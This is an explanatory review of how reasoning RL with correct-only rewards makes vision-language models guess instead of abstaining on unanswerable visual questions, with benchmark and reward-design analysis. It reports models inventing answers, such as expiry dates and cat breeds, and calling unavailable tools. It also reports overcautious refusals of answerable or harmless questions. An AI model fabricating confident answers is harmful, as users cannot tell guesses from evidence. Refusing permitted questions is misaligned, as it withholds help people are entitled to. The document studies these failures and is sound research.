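# Abstention and Overconfidence on Unanswerable Visual Questions After Reasoning RL

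## What makes a visual question unanswerable, and how reasoning RL works

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Suppose someone gives one a photo of a kitchen counter. On the counter stand a red kettle, three mugs and a carton of milk, and the side of the carton that carries the date faces the wall. The person asks four questions:

1. What colour is the kettle?
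2. When does the milk expire?
3. What breed is the cat next to the kettle?
4. How many mugs are there: (A) one, (B) two, (C) five or (D) six?

The photo shows the answer to the kettle question. The other questions have no good answer, for different reasons. The milk's expiry date isn't visible in the photo, there is no cat, and the correct answer to the mug question, "three", isn't among the options.

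The milk, cat and mug questions are unanswerable visual questions because the image and text do not contain enough valid information to answer them. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient or the question is invalid. A model that writes "14 March", "Siamese" or "(B)" is guessing, and the reader cannot tell that guess from an answer based on the photo.

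*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) uses a working definition in which a question is answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and unanswerable otherwise. Questions with several equally defensible answers therefore also count as unanswerable. If the three mugs are blue, white and green, "What colour is the mug?" is unanswerable because any single colour would be an arbitrary pick.

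The evidence needed to answer a visual question can be missing for many reasons. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, labelled the causes for 926 unanswerable questions about unedited photographs. A question could have several labels, so the shares overlap. In 52% of the questions, the relevant object was too small or the resolution too low, and in 44% it was blocked or otherwise out of view. Cropping and unreadable text each accounted for about 11%, and objects absent from the scene for 9.5%. Under 2% needed outside knowledge. These figures are a poor guide to how often users encounter each problem, because a language model wrote the questions and 44% of the whole benchmark is about counting objects, which is harder when they are small or overlap.

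Something can be present in a scene without being visible in the photo, and *VB* (2026), a benchmark of questions about what a photo lets a viewer see, tests whether models can tell the difference. The expiry date on the milk carton is present but not visible, so turning the carton around and taking another photo would answer the question. The cat is neither present nor visible, which makes the question about its breed a false-premise question, one that assumes something untrue of the image. Another photo of the counter would not make that question answerable. The model should say that there is no cat, because a reply like "I can't make out the breed" implies that there is one.

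The mug question is unanswerable for a different reason. The image shows how many mugs there are, but the correct number is missing from the options. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, call this Absent Answer Detection and built 820 examples by deleting the correct option from ordinary multiple-choice questions. They also shuffled answer sets between questions, so that a question about mugs might come with a list of cities, and shuffled images, so that the question no longer fitted the picture. People then removed the accidental matches. Most test sets for abstention are made by altering answerable questions in ways like these. *Dr. No* (2026) describes another set, UNK-VQA, whose makers replaced nouns, changed attributes or mismatched the scene. Replacing "kettle" with "toaster" in the kettle question, for example, turns it into a false-premise question.

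### Two reasons to abstain

A model can also have a good reason to abstain when the input is fine. Suppose a photo shows a kitchen wall clock with its hands in plain view, and the question is what time it shows. The photo contains the answer, but a model that misreads three out of four clocks would do better to say that it isn't sure.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, represents the two reasons as separate functions. Answerability, $a(x)$, depends only on the input $x$, while confidence, $c(x, y)$, also depends on the model's candidate answer $y$. So the milk question is unanswerable for every model, but the clock question may be one that a strong model should answer and a weak model should abstain from.

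A developer probably can't rely on a single confidence threshold to handle both likely errors and unanswerable questions. The best evidence for this comes from text-only models. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, gave five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and measured confidence by the probability each model assigned to its own answer. For the smallest model, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers to answerable questions, and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable ones. Low confidence signaled a likely error, but it barely distinguished answerable questions the model got wrong from unanswerable ones.

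A common way to score such a signal is AUROC, here the probability that the signal ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers that Wagner trained on answer confidence scored 0.54 to 0.67, while classifiers that read the model's internal activations scored 0.97 to 0.99. The second range overstates how well the activations work, because the unanswerable questions in this dataset were worded differently from the rest, and a simple word-counting classifier that didn't use the model at all scored 0.87. On real questions from Reddit, some with false premises, the activation classifiers dropped to between 0.69 and 0.73, and the confidence classifiers dropped to between 0.50 and 0.58, close to chance.

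None of these models was given an image, and asking some of them directly whether they could answer worked better than using answer probability, at least on the first dataset. The result is still a warning for anyone testing a VLM, because a model could accurately estimate how often it misreads clocks and still name the breed of a cat that isn't in the image.

### Abstention and safety refusal

Wen and colleagues add human values as a third reason to decline, and count refusals of harmful requests as abstention. That usage is too broad here, because a VLM that responds to the milk question with "Sorry, I can't help with that" has withheld an answer without showing that it detected the missing date.

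In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) sort refusals by whether the model cites insufficient visual evidence, safety, or no clear reason. They tested three open VLMs of 2 to 8 billion parameters on harmless unanswerable questions, sometimes adding an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and answer benign ones normally. Because the questions were harmless, the instruction should have made no difference. It made almost none for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the smallest model, InternVL3-2B, refused 13 percentage points more often when the instruction came before the question. Some apparent abstention may therefore be a general readiness to refuse, which a count of refusals alone can't distinguish from abstention over missing evidence.

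Mixed replies, such as "I can't see the date, but it's probably March," also complicate scoring. Wen and colleagues treat them as partial abstention. Suresh and colleagues count a hedged answer as an attempt, and separately flag any reply that mixes refusal with an attempt. The stricter rule seems safer for a tester, since the user still gets a made-up date.

### Earlier work: VizWiz and selective answering

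Visual question answering first got unanswerable questions in large numbers from VizWiz, a phone app that from 2011 let blind users photograph something, ask a spoken question about it and get an answer from people online. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned over 31,000 of these questions into a dataset and collected ten new answers to each. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the answers were "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image". Users asked things like when food expired or what temperature the oven was set to, and had no way to check that the photo showed it. Models trained on an ordinary visual question-answering dataset were right on only 6 to 7% of the unanswerable questions. Training on VizWiz raised that to about 80%. Part of the gain was probably easy to achieve, since blurry photos can be recognized without reading the question. A classifier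 that saw only the image was nearly as good at detecting unanswerable cases as one that also saw the question. Systems also answered unanswerable questions about sharp photos. In *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, Davis (2021) quotes an earlier review's complaint that systems gave high-confidence answers even to questions that made no sense for the image.

VizWiz was mostly about faults in the input. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) addressed the other reason to abstain, the model's own unreliability. In selective visual question answering, a model may answer or abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate on those. The paper's most accurate model scored about 70% on a standard test. To keep risk down to 1%, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions when it used its own output probabilities to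 choose them. A separate component, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, raised coverage to 15.6%. Perfect selection would have raised coverage to about 66%.

They also proposed a single score, Effective Reliability, which gives up to one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty of $c$ for an answer that is entirely wrong. With $c = 10$, the same model scored −153% when it answered everything and +26% when it could abstain. The choice of penalty depends on how the model will be used. For example, a developer whose model reads medicine labels to blind users would want a large one.

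### How reasoning RL works

Reasoning RL, which papers often call RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), trains a model by having it attempt questions and reinforcing the attempts that earn a high reward. In each attempt, the model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. It receives an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on how the model reached it or how sure it sounded. *HopChain* (2026) gives the usual form for VLMs, where the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

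The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in text models, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used it to raise a model's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. VLM developers have taken over much the same recipe, as in *LoopVL* (2026). One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives an image and a question and produces several complete responses. Each one is a rollout. Because the model samples its words with some randomness, the rollouts differ. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 per question, *DeepSeekMath* 64.
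2. A checker compares each final answer with the reference and assigns the reward.
3. The algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the rest of its group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. An update to the model's weights makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of the change, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, keep the update modest.

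For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO takes the group average as its yardstick instead, which saves a great deal of memory and computation.

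If two of eight rollouts on the clock question give the right time, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one rollout were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so correct answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so implementations such as the one in *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator.

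Every token (roughly, every word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the model misreads the hour hand but arrives at the right time by chance, the update reinforces the misreading along with the answer. A rollout that ends in "I can't read this clock" matches no reference answer, so it gets the same zero reward as a wrong time.

Many recipes also give a small reward for formatting. *DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, rewards the model for putting its reasoning between the proper tags. This reward does not depend on the answer, so it does not distinguish an abstention from a wrong guess.

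### The question

Does training with an outcome reward lower abstention, raise unwarranted confidence, or both?

Either effect can occur without the other. After training, a model might answer the cat question just as often as before, but with a stated confidence of 95% instead of 60%. That would be a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Or the model might abstain less often while its calibration stays the same. A developer who measures only one effect could miss the other.

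Reasoning RL may also affect confidence, apart from any effect on abstention. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO made its 7-billion-parameter model's most frequent answer across many tries more likely to be correct, but did not raise the chance that at least one try was correct. Training seems to have concentrated the model's output on answers it could already produce. That helps when a question is answerable, but researchers have to measure whether it also makes a model settle firmly on one invented answer, such as a date, when the question is unanswerable.

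VLMs rarely abstain to begin with. He and Chen asked eight open models and three closed ones unanswerable questions without hinting that they could abstain. Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, averaged 11.4% for the open models and 16.3% for the closed ones. A low figure after reasoning RL therefore proves little without the same model's figure from before the RL. Most of the before-and-after evidence comes from open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the leading commercial systems, which are much larger, may respond differently to the training.

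## Why rewarding only correct answers favours guessing

An outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives an abstention the same score as an error. Suppose a model's best guess at a question has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward for guessing is

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

and the reward for abstaining is always 0. Guessing therefore never earns less than abstaining, and it earns more whenever the guess can succeed, however small $p$ is. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the example of a random pick among four options, which earns 0.25 on average. A model that is only 1% sure of its reading of a clock also does better, on average, to name a time.

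Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, for any question marked right or wrong, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer. They assume that an abstention always scores 0 and that at least one possible response scores 1. The model may not know which response that is, but if the list of possible responses is finite, at least one must have a positive chance of scoring 1, so its expected score is above 0.

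The same arithmetic distorts the rankings in tests that developers use to compare models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Penalizing every failure equally doesn't remove the incentive to guess. The binary reward in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. Because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, the advantages are identical to those from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. The incentive changes only if an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer, as in the rewards that a later section describes.

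### A group of eight rollouts

Take the kitchen clock again, this time with four times to choose from and a model that can't read the hands. Of eight rollouts, two pick the right option by luck, four pick a wrong one and two abstain. Two of the eight are correct, as in the earlier clock example, so the advantages are the same:

| Rollouts | Reward each | Advantage each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
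| 2 correct guesses | 1 | +1.73 | +3.46 |
| 4 wrong guesses | 0 | −0.58 | −2.31 |
| 2 abstentions | 0 | −0.58 | −1.15 |

An abstention gets the same advantage as a wrong guess. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so if the two abstentions total −1.15, the six guesses total +1.15. Training therefore tends to make whatever the guesses have in common, such as ending in a letter, more likely. The same holds for any group with at least one correct answer and at least one abstention. An abstention can never have a positive advantage under this reward, because it scores 0, the lowest possible score.

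Lucky guesses are common when there are few options. If a model picks at random among four options, about 90% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer. If each guess has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, fewer than 1% of groups do.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that GRPO gives a lucky guess the same weight as a correct answer reached by reasoning. In a group of 16, a lone correct rollout has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct rollout when half the group is right. Requiring free-form answers only partly prevents lucky guesses. In a set of about 7,400 supposedly open-ended mathematics problems, 56% had answers from a small or limited set. For 24%, the answer was a whole number between −10 and 10, which a random guess in that range gets right about 5% of the time. Visual questions that ask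 for a count, a colour, or a yes or no are probably at least as easy to answer correctly by luck.

Wang and colleagues propose giving every correct rollout a fixed weight, regardless of how rare success was. A 0.5-billion-parameter text model trained this way averaged 36.6% over eight mathematics tests, compared with 34.2% with GRPO. However, the method still penalises abstentions as much as wrong answers, because both receive the same negative advantage.

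Wei and colleagues trained two text-only models with GRPO and the binary reward, then tested them on four sets of factual questions without letting them look anything up. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 14.8% to zero, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 15.9% to 0.8%. Llama's correct answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%, or about two additional errors for each additional correct answer.

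Allowing a model to abstain doesn't prevent guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter text model on logic puzzles with a prompt that explicitly allowed "I don't know". With no penalty for errors, the trained model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong.

One serious argument for the binary reward is that a model that abstains on a hard problem never produces the occasional success that training could reinforce. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) analyses this effect in a simplified mathematical model of training. In that analysis, a trained system with a binary reward eventually attempts and solves every problem from almost any starting point, whereas one penalised for errors may stop attempting problems before it has learned to solve them. In the paper's experiments with text models, training with a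 penalty also produced fewer correct submissions. The paper treats when to answer in deployment as a separate decision, which a developer can make after training.

### When every rollout scores zero

Now suppose the training set also includes an unanswerable question, the one about the milk's expiry date, and no reply can match the answer key. Six rollouts invent dates and two say the date isn't visible. All eight score 0, so every advantage is 0.

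*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this loss of signal as a general fault of the algorithm, and says developers can easily miss it because the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable. Such a group influences the model only through the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. The proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes that some response scores 1, so it doesn't apply to a truly unanswerable question, on which guessing and abstaining earn the same score.

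An outcome reward therefore doesn't directly teach a model to invent expiry dates, but it misses the best opportunities to teach the model to abstain. *KARL* (2026), a study of factual question answering in text models, finds that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate among the groups that affect how a model learns to abstain. Under a binary reward, those groups have no effect.

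The pressure to guess has to come from somewhere else, and there are three likely places.

**Hard answerable questions.** These work like the clock example. The model can't find the answer, but the answer exists, so luck pays.

**Unanswerable questions with a spurious answer key.** Suppose a question asks how many mugs are in a photo of three, the options are one, two, five and six, and the key wrongly marks "two" as correct. A rollout that picks "two" gets a positive advantage, while one that correctly objects that three isn't listed gets a negative one. A developer could create such keys by accident from VizWiz, a dataset of photos and questions from blind users. Some annotators gave an answer even where most wrote "unanswerable", so dropping the "unanswerable" labels and keeping the rest would turn their guesses into the key. Errors in keys are common enough to matter. Ravikumar cites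 an audit that found errors in an average of 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a widely used text-only exam benchmark.

**Formats that require an answer.** A formatting reward is neutral only if abstentions can also receive it. If six rollouts on the milk question put an invented date in the required answer box and get a bonus of 0.1, while two explain outside the box that the date isn't visible and get no bonus, the invented dates have an advantage of +0.58 and the abstentions −1.73. A bonus of 0.01 would have almost exactly the same effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies even a tiny difference when it is the only one in the group. *Physics-R1* (2026), which trains models on visual physics problems, reports a related fault in a five-part reward. Among wrong answers, the extra parts reinforced LaTeX formatting that a model could get right without solving the problem.

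A developer can fix answer keys and formats but can't simply remove hard answerable questions, because the training is meant to teach the model to solve them. Guessing on these questions does little harm unless the habit generalizes. For example, a model that learned to guess the time on an unreadable clock might also guess the expiry date on a milk carton when the date isn't legible.

Text models do seem to generalize this way. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) found that reasoning RL makes models more likely to call software tools that aren't available, which is fairly similar to describing a cat that isn't in the photo. According to Ravikumar, this happened even when the models were trained only on school mathematics, with no tools. Ravikumar attributes this to the training teaching the model always to produce an answer.

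That may not be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in the same study when a prompt switched the model into reasoning without further training. Writing out a chain of reasoning may itself encourage a model to commit to an answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, also find that reasoning RL increases hallucination, but they attribute this to the training dynamics, including noisy updates and a tendency to settle on poor solutions. A before-and-after comparison can show that abstention fell, but not which of these causes was responsible.

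### The Hallucination Tax study

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) is the fullest text-only comparison of this kind. The "tax" is that models decline unanswerable questions less often after reasoning RL. Song and colleagues trained four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) for 200 steps each on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset.

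The algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), not GRPO. PPO is an older method that compares each response's score with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. The incentive is much the same, because if the second model predicts some chance of success on a problem, an abstention that scores 0 falls below that prediction.

To make unanswerable problems, Song and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the competition problems in one of five ways:

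- delete a necessary fact, such as the length of a race in a question about money raised per kilometre
- make a fact vague, for example by changing "20 white pebbles" to "more than 20"
- add an impossible condition, such as a machine that produces 30 cans every 0 minutes
- ask about something the problem never mentions, such as the marbles of a person who isn't in it
- remove the question itself

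The rewriting model could choose the method and could decline problems that didn't suit any of them. The result is the Synthetic Unanswerable Math dataset, or SUM. Two authors checked a sample and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o. Their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519), which suggests that even experts find it hard to tell whether an olympiad problem is still solvable. Because some rewrites are wrong, training on them will sometimes reward a model for abstaining on a problem it could have solved. For testing, the team kept 246 unanswerable problems that people had verified.

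Every prompt told the model to put "I don't know." in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. Only that exact reply counted as a refusal, so "the problem lacks information" in the box would have counted as an answer.

After ordinary RL, refusal fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of maths word problems that people had labelled as unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The paper reports that the largest relative falls were over 80%, but average refusal rates were only between 0 and about 20% before training. This version of the training used only the original competition problems, so unanswerable problems with bad answer keys can't have caused the fall, unless some were included by accident. The fall is what one would expect if models that learn to guess on hard answerable problems also guess on unanswerable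 ones.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Each cell in the table below gives the result after ordinary RL, then the result with 10% SUM. The first three result columns show refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last shows the simple average of accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | UMWP | SUM test set | SelfAware | Average accuracy |
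|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

The three larger models changed greatly, and their accuracy fell by two to four percentage points on average. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, were on a competition test with only 40 problems. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse mathematics problems until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

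Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable did little for any model. One likely reason is that rewarded abstentions were too rare. Each update used 1,024 problems, of which about ten would have been unanswerable, and a model that abstains on a tenth of those produces one abstention to reinforce. GRPO has a similar problem, because a model that abstains 30% of the time has a 94% chance of producing at least one abstention in a group of eight responses, but a model that abstains 1% of the time has only an 8% chance. Including unanswerable questions from the start is probably better than adding them after ordinary RL has nearly eliminated abstention.

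Too many unanswerable problems also lowered accuracy. When half the problems were unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, although Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%.

The transfer to SelfAware is the hardest result to interpret. The models had trained only on mathematics, while SelfAware consists of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty. But all five accuracy tests were mathematical, so the study doesn't show how often the models refused factual questions that do have answers. A refusal rate of 99% could reflect excellent judgement or a tendency to say "I don't know" to nearly anything that isn't a mathematics problem.

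Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, later used SUM to train a 3-billion-parameter text model with GRPO, on a mix in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. They object to rewarding a bare "I don't know" and also reward the model for identifying what is missing.

### What carries over to images

The reward arithmetic is the same for visual questions, because it doesn't depend on whether a question includes a picture. *Physics-R1* recommends the same right-or-wrong reward for visual physics that developers use for text. The reward therefore favours guessing when a VLM can't read a diagram, just as it does when a text model can't solve an equation. This doesn't show that abstention actually falls, and a later section covers the direct evidence from VLMs.

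The remedy is less certain to transfer to visual questions, because models can discover missing information differently in mathematics. One SUM problem states that someone wrote consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erased one, and gives the average of the rest. It omits the original problem's statement that the numbers began with 1. After ordinary RL, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and gave an answer. After training with SUM, the model tried to solve the problem and abstained because it found two unknowns with infinitely many possible combinations.

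A VLM looking for the date on the milk carton may not encounter such a contradiction. It has to notice that the relevant side faces the wall. If it misreads a smudge as "14 March", its subsequent reasoning can be consistent and still rest on a date that isn't there. Training on unanswerable mathematics might make a VLM more likely to abstain, but it can't be expected to make the model read images more accurately.

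The form of the reply also matters more. A reward that checks only for "I don't know" would credit that answer on a false-premise question, such as the one about the cat's breed, where the model should say that there is no cat.

The size of the drop in abstention may also differ. The open VLMs that He and Chen tested rarely abstained without a hint that they could, which leaves little room for a decline. Song and colleagues offered the option in every prompt. A VLM that almost never abstains without that instruction might still abstain much less after RL when given it, so testing only with the plain prompt could miss the decline.

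## How to test whether a model abstains

A test of abstention needs unanswerable questions, answerable ones for comparison, and a rule for deciding which replies count as declining. These choices can change the result more than swapping one model for another. The work goes in this order:

1. Collect unanswerable questions, and answerable ones about similar images.
2. Check that neither the wording nor the image alone gives away which questions are unanswerable.
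3. Choose one or more prompts and use the same ones for every model.
4. Label each response as an attempt, an abstention or something else.
5. Report the errors on both kinds of question.

### Collecting the questions

The quickest way to get unanswerable questions is to alter answerable ones. Madhusudhan and colleagues did this to build MM-AQA, which has 2,079 questions, 942 of them unanswerable. They took questions from MMMU, a university-level exam with images, and MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents, and used 22 methods to make them unanswerable. Some methods hide evidence, for instance by covering at least 70% of an image with black rectangles or removing half of the relevant pages. Others change only the question, so that it asks about an object the image doesn't show or a year the document doesn't cover.

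If an exam question states every number in its text, it stays answerable when someone masks the diagram. The team therefore used a language model to rate how much each exam question depended on its image, and altered images only where the question needed them. Two VLMs then tried to answer each altered question. The team kept the question if both VLMs labeled it unanswerable, altered it again if both could answer it, and sent it to a person if the VLMs disagreed. Human reviewers confirmed 98% of a sample of the accepted questions.

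Some of the labels are debatable. One alteration changes numbers in a document. A model that reports a changed number has read the page correctly, and it can't detect the change unless the edit leaves visible traces. Another alteration adds a note that contradicts an otherwise intact document, and a careful reader might reasonably trust the document over the note.

He and Chen built their benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs in which evidence is missing for one or more of the six causes described earlier. A large VLM wrote the candidate questions, and 30,386 passed a first quality check. A filter for giveaways, explained below, cut these to 8,357, of which 4,066 were supposedly unanswerable. Another model compared those 4,066 with the photographs and approved only 926 (23%), which suggests that unanswerable questions written by a model need checking before use. He and Chen added 926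 answerable questions to match. A human expert checked 100 test questions and found 93 correctly annotated, six wrong and one borderline.

The largest of these sets comes from Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*. It has 12,158 free-form questions about 2,334 images, all written by VLMs and all unanswerable. They fall into four categories, which the authors illustrate with a picture of elephants near water:

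- **Context dependent** (3,122 questions): why the elephants are gathering there, which the picture doesn't explain.
- **False premise** (2,623): a question that assumes a blizzard on a snowy tundra.
- **Subjective or philosophical** (3,983): whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings.
- **Vague description** (2,430): a question about "the thing", with no hint of which thing.

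The subjective category fits poorly with the others. A model that agrees that a scene evokes interconnectedness has given an opinion, which is a different fault from inventing an expiry date. Models rarely decline subjective questions, which lowers their average refusal rate. In tests by Suresh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no added instruction refused 71% of false-premise questions but only 6% of subjective ones. Its overall refusal rate was 35%, but would have been 49% without the subjective questions.

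MM-AQA and MoHoBench filtered their questions in opposite directions, so a tester shouldn't compare results from the two. MM-AQA kept questions that two VLMs recognized as unanswerable, which favours easy cases. MoHoBench kept only questions that at least three of five strong VLMs tried to answer, which favours hard ones. The average refusal rate on MoHoBench across 28 models was 21.3%, but because of the filter, that figure is a poor estimate of how often the same models decline ordinary unanswerable questions.

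### Checking for giveaways

If a test maker creates unanswerable questions by painting grey patches over photos, a model could score perfectly on abstention by answering "I don't know" whenever a photo has a grey patch, without using the question. Wording can create the same shortcut if the unanswerable questions are longer or phrased differently from the answerable ones.

He and Chen test whether the text or the image alone is enough to predict if a question is answerable. They give Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the question and any answer options, or only the image. They record the model's internal activations just before it would start to reply, and train a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from those activations whether the question is answerable. The probe trains on four fifths of the questions and predicts the rest, and they repeat this with a different fifth held out each time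 until every question has a prediction. Always guessing the more common label would score between 50% and 57%, depending on the test set. A score well above that means that half of the input is enough to predict answerability.

They ran the test on VAD-R and three older sets, MM-UPD, UNK-VQA and TUBench. Miyai and colleagues made MM-UPD by deleting options and shuffling answers and images. UNK-VQA is the set of altered nouns, attributes and scenes mentioned earlier. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used ten strategies to make the 1,151 unanswerable questions in *TUBench*, which also has 1,203 answerable ones and covers four kinds of image. For a screenshot of computer code, for example, they cut out the line that sets a variable's starting value and asked what the program prints.

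| Test set | What makes the question unanswerable | Probe accuracy, text only | Probe accuracy, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | Correct option deleted | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD | Options from another question | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD | Image from another question | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| TUBench | Code missing or random | 57.3% | 61.9% |
| TUBench | Condition missing from a geometry problem | 77.2% | 50.0% |
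| TUBench | Table cells obscured | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| TUBench | Detail not visible in a photo | 77.9% | 50.1% |
| UNK-VQA | Various alterations | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| VAD-R | Natural gaps in unedited photos | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Across all of MM-UPD, the text-only probe was right 90.2% of the time. This is only partly a fault, because a model should abstain when the text alone makes a question unanswerable, as when a question about mugs comes with a list of cities. But such a question doesn't test whether the model used the photo.

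TUBench criticizes this kind of random pairing on the grounds that VLMs easily spot a question that has nothing to do with the image. It uses human-written questions that are closely related to the image instead, such as whether a television in a photo is larger than 15 inches. The text-only probe still reached 77.9% on the photo questions. People writing unanswerable questions probably drift toward certain topics and phrasings.

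Models don't always exploit a giveaway. A trained probe can identify the unanswerable tables almost perfectly from their obscured cells, yet He and Chen report that GPT-4 Turbo classified only 52.0% of the table questions correctly, barely better than a coin flip. The greater danger is that a developer who trains a model on half of such a set and tests it on the other half may teach it to detect patches and mistake this for abstention. Testing on a set that someone else built by a different method is safer.

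VAD-R's scores near 50% should also be discounted somewhat. He and Chen had already used a text-only probe on the same model to discard the most predictable two thirds of their candidate questions, so a similar probe was bound to do poorly on the rest. A different model might detect cues that this one missed. The probe was also trained on only 300 VAD-R questions, compared with more than 15,000 for MM-UPD, although 400 were enough to reveal cues in the questions about obscured tables.

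A tester who can't read a model's activations can start with something cruder, such as the word-counting classifier from Wagner's text-only study.

### Choosing the prompt

He and Chen put the VAD-R test questions to eleven VLMs in two ways. In the direct mode, which produced the low averages given earlier, they gave the model only the photo and the question. In the judgment mode, they asked the model to answer yes or no to whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image alone. The table gives abstention recall, counting a "no" as an abstention, and answerable recall, the share of answerable questions that the model attempted or judged answerable.

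| Model | Abstention recall, direct | Abstention recall, judgment | Answerable recall, direct | Answerable recall, judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 11.4% | 78.0% | 100.0% | 77.2% |
| Three closed models, average | 16.3% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 100.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 100.0% | 90.1% |
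| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 38.4% |

When asked whether a question was answerable, the models could often tell that it wasn't, but without that prompt they answered it anyway. He and Chen found that the models' internal activations also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, even in the direct mode. They hypothesize, but don't test, that standard training rewards answers so heavily that a model gives one regardless.

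Part of the jump comes from models rejecting all questions more readily. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest case, because it rejected nearly every unanswerable question but also 62% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected only 10% of the answerable ones. A general tendency to reject questions can't explain the whole jump, because it would raise both rejection rates equally, and the open models on average rejected 78% of the unanswerable questions and 23% of the answerable ones.

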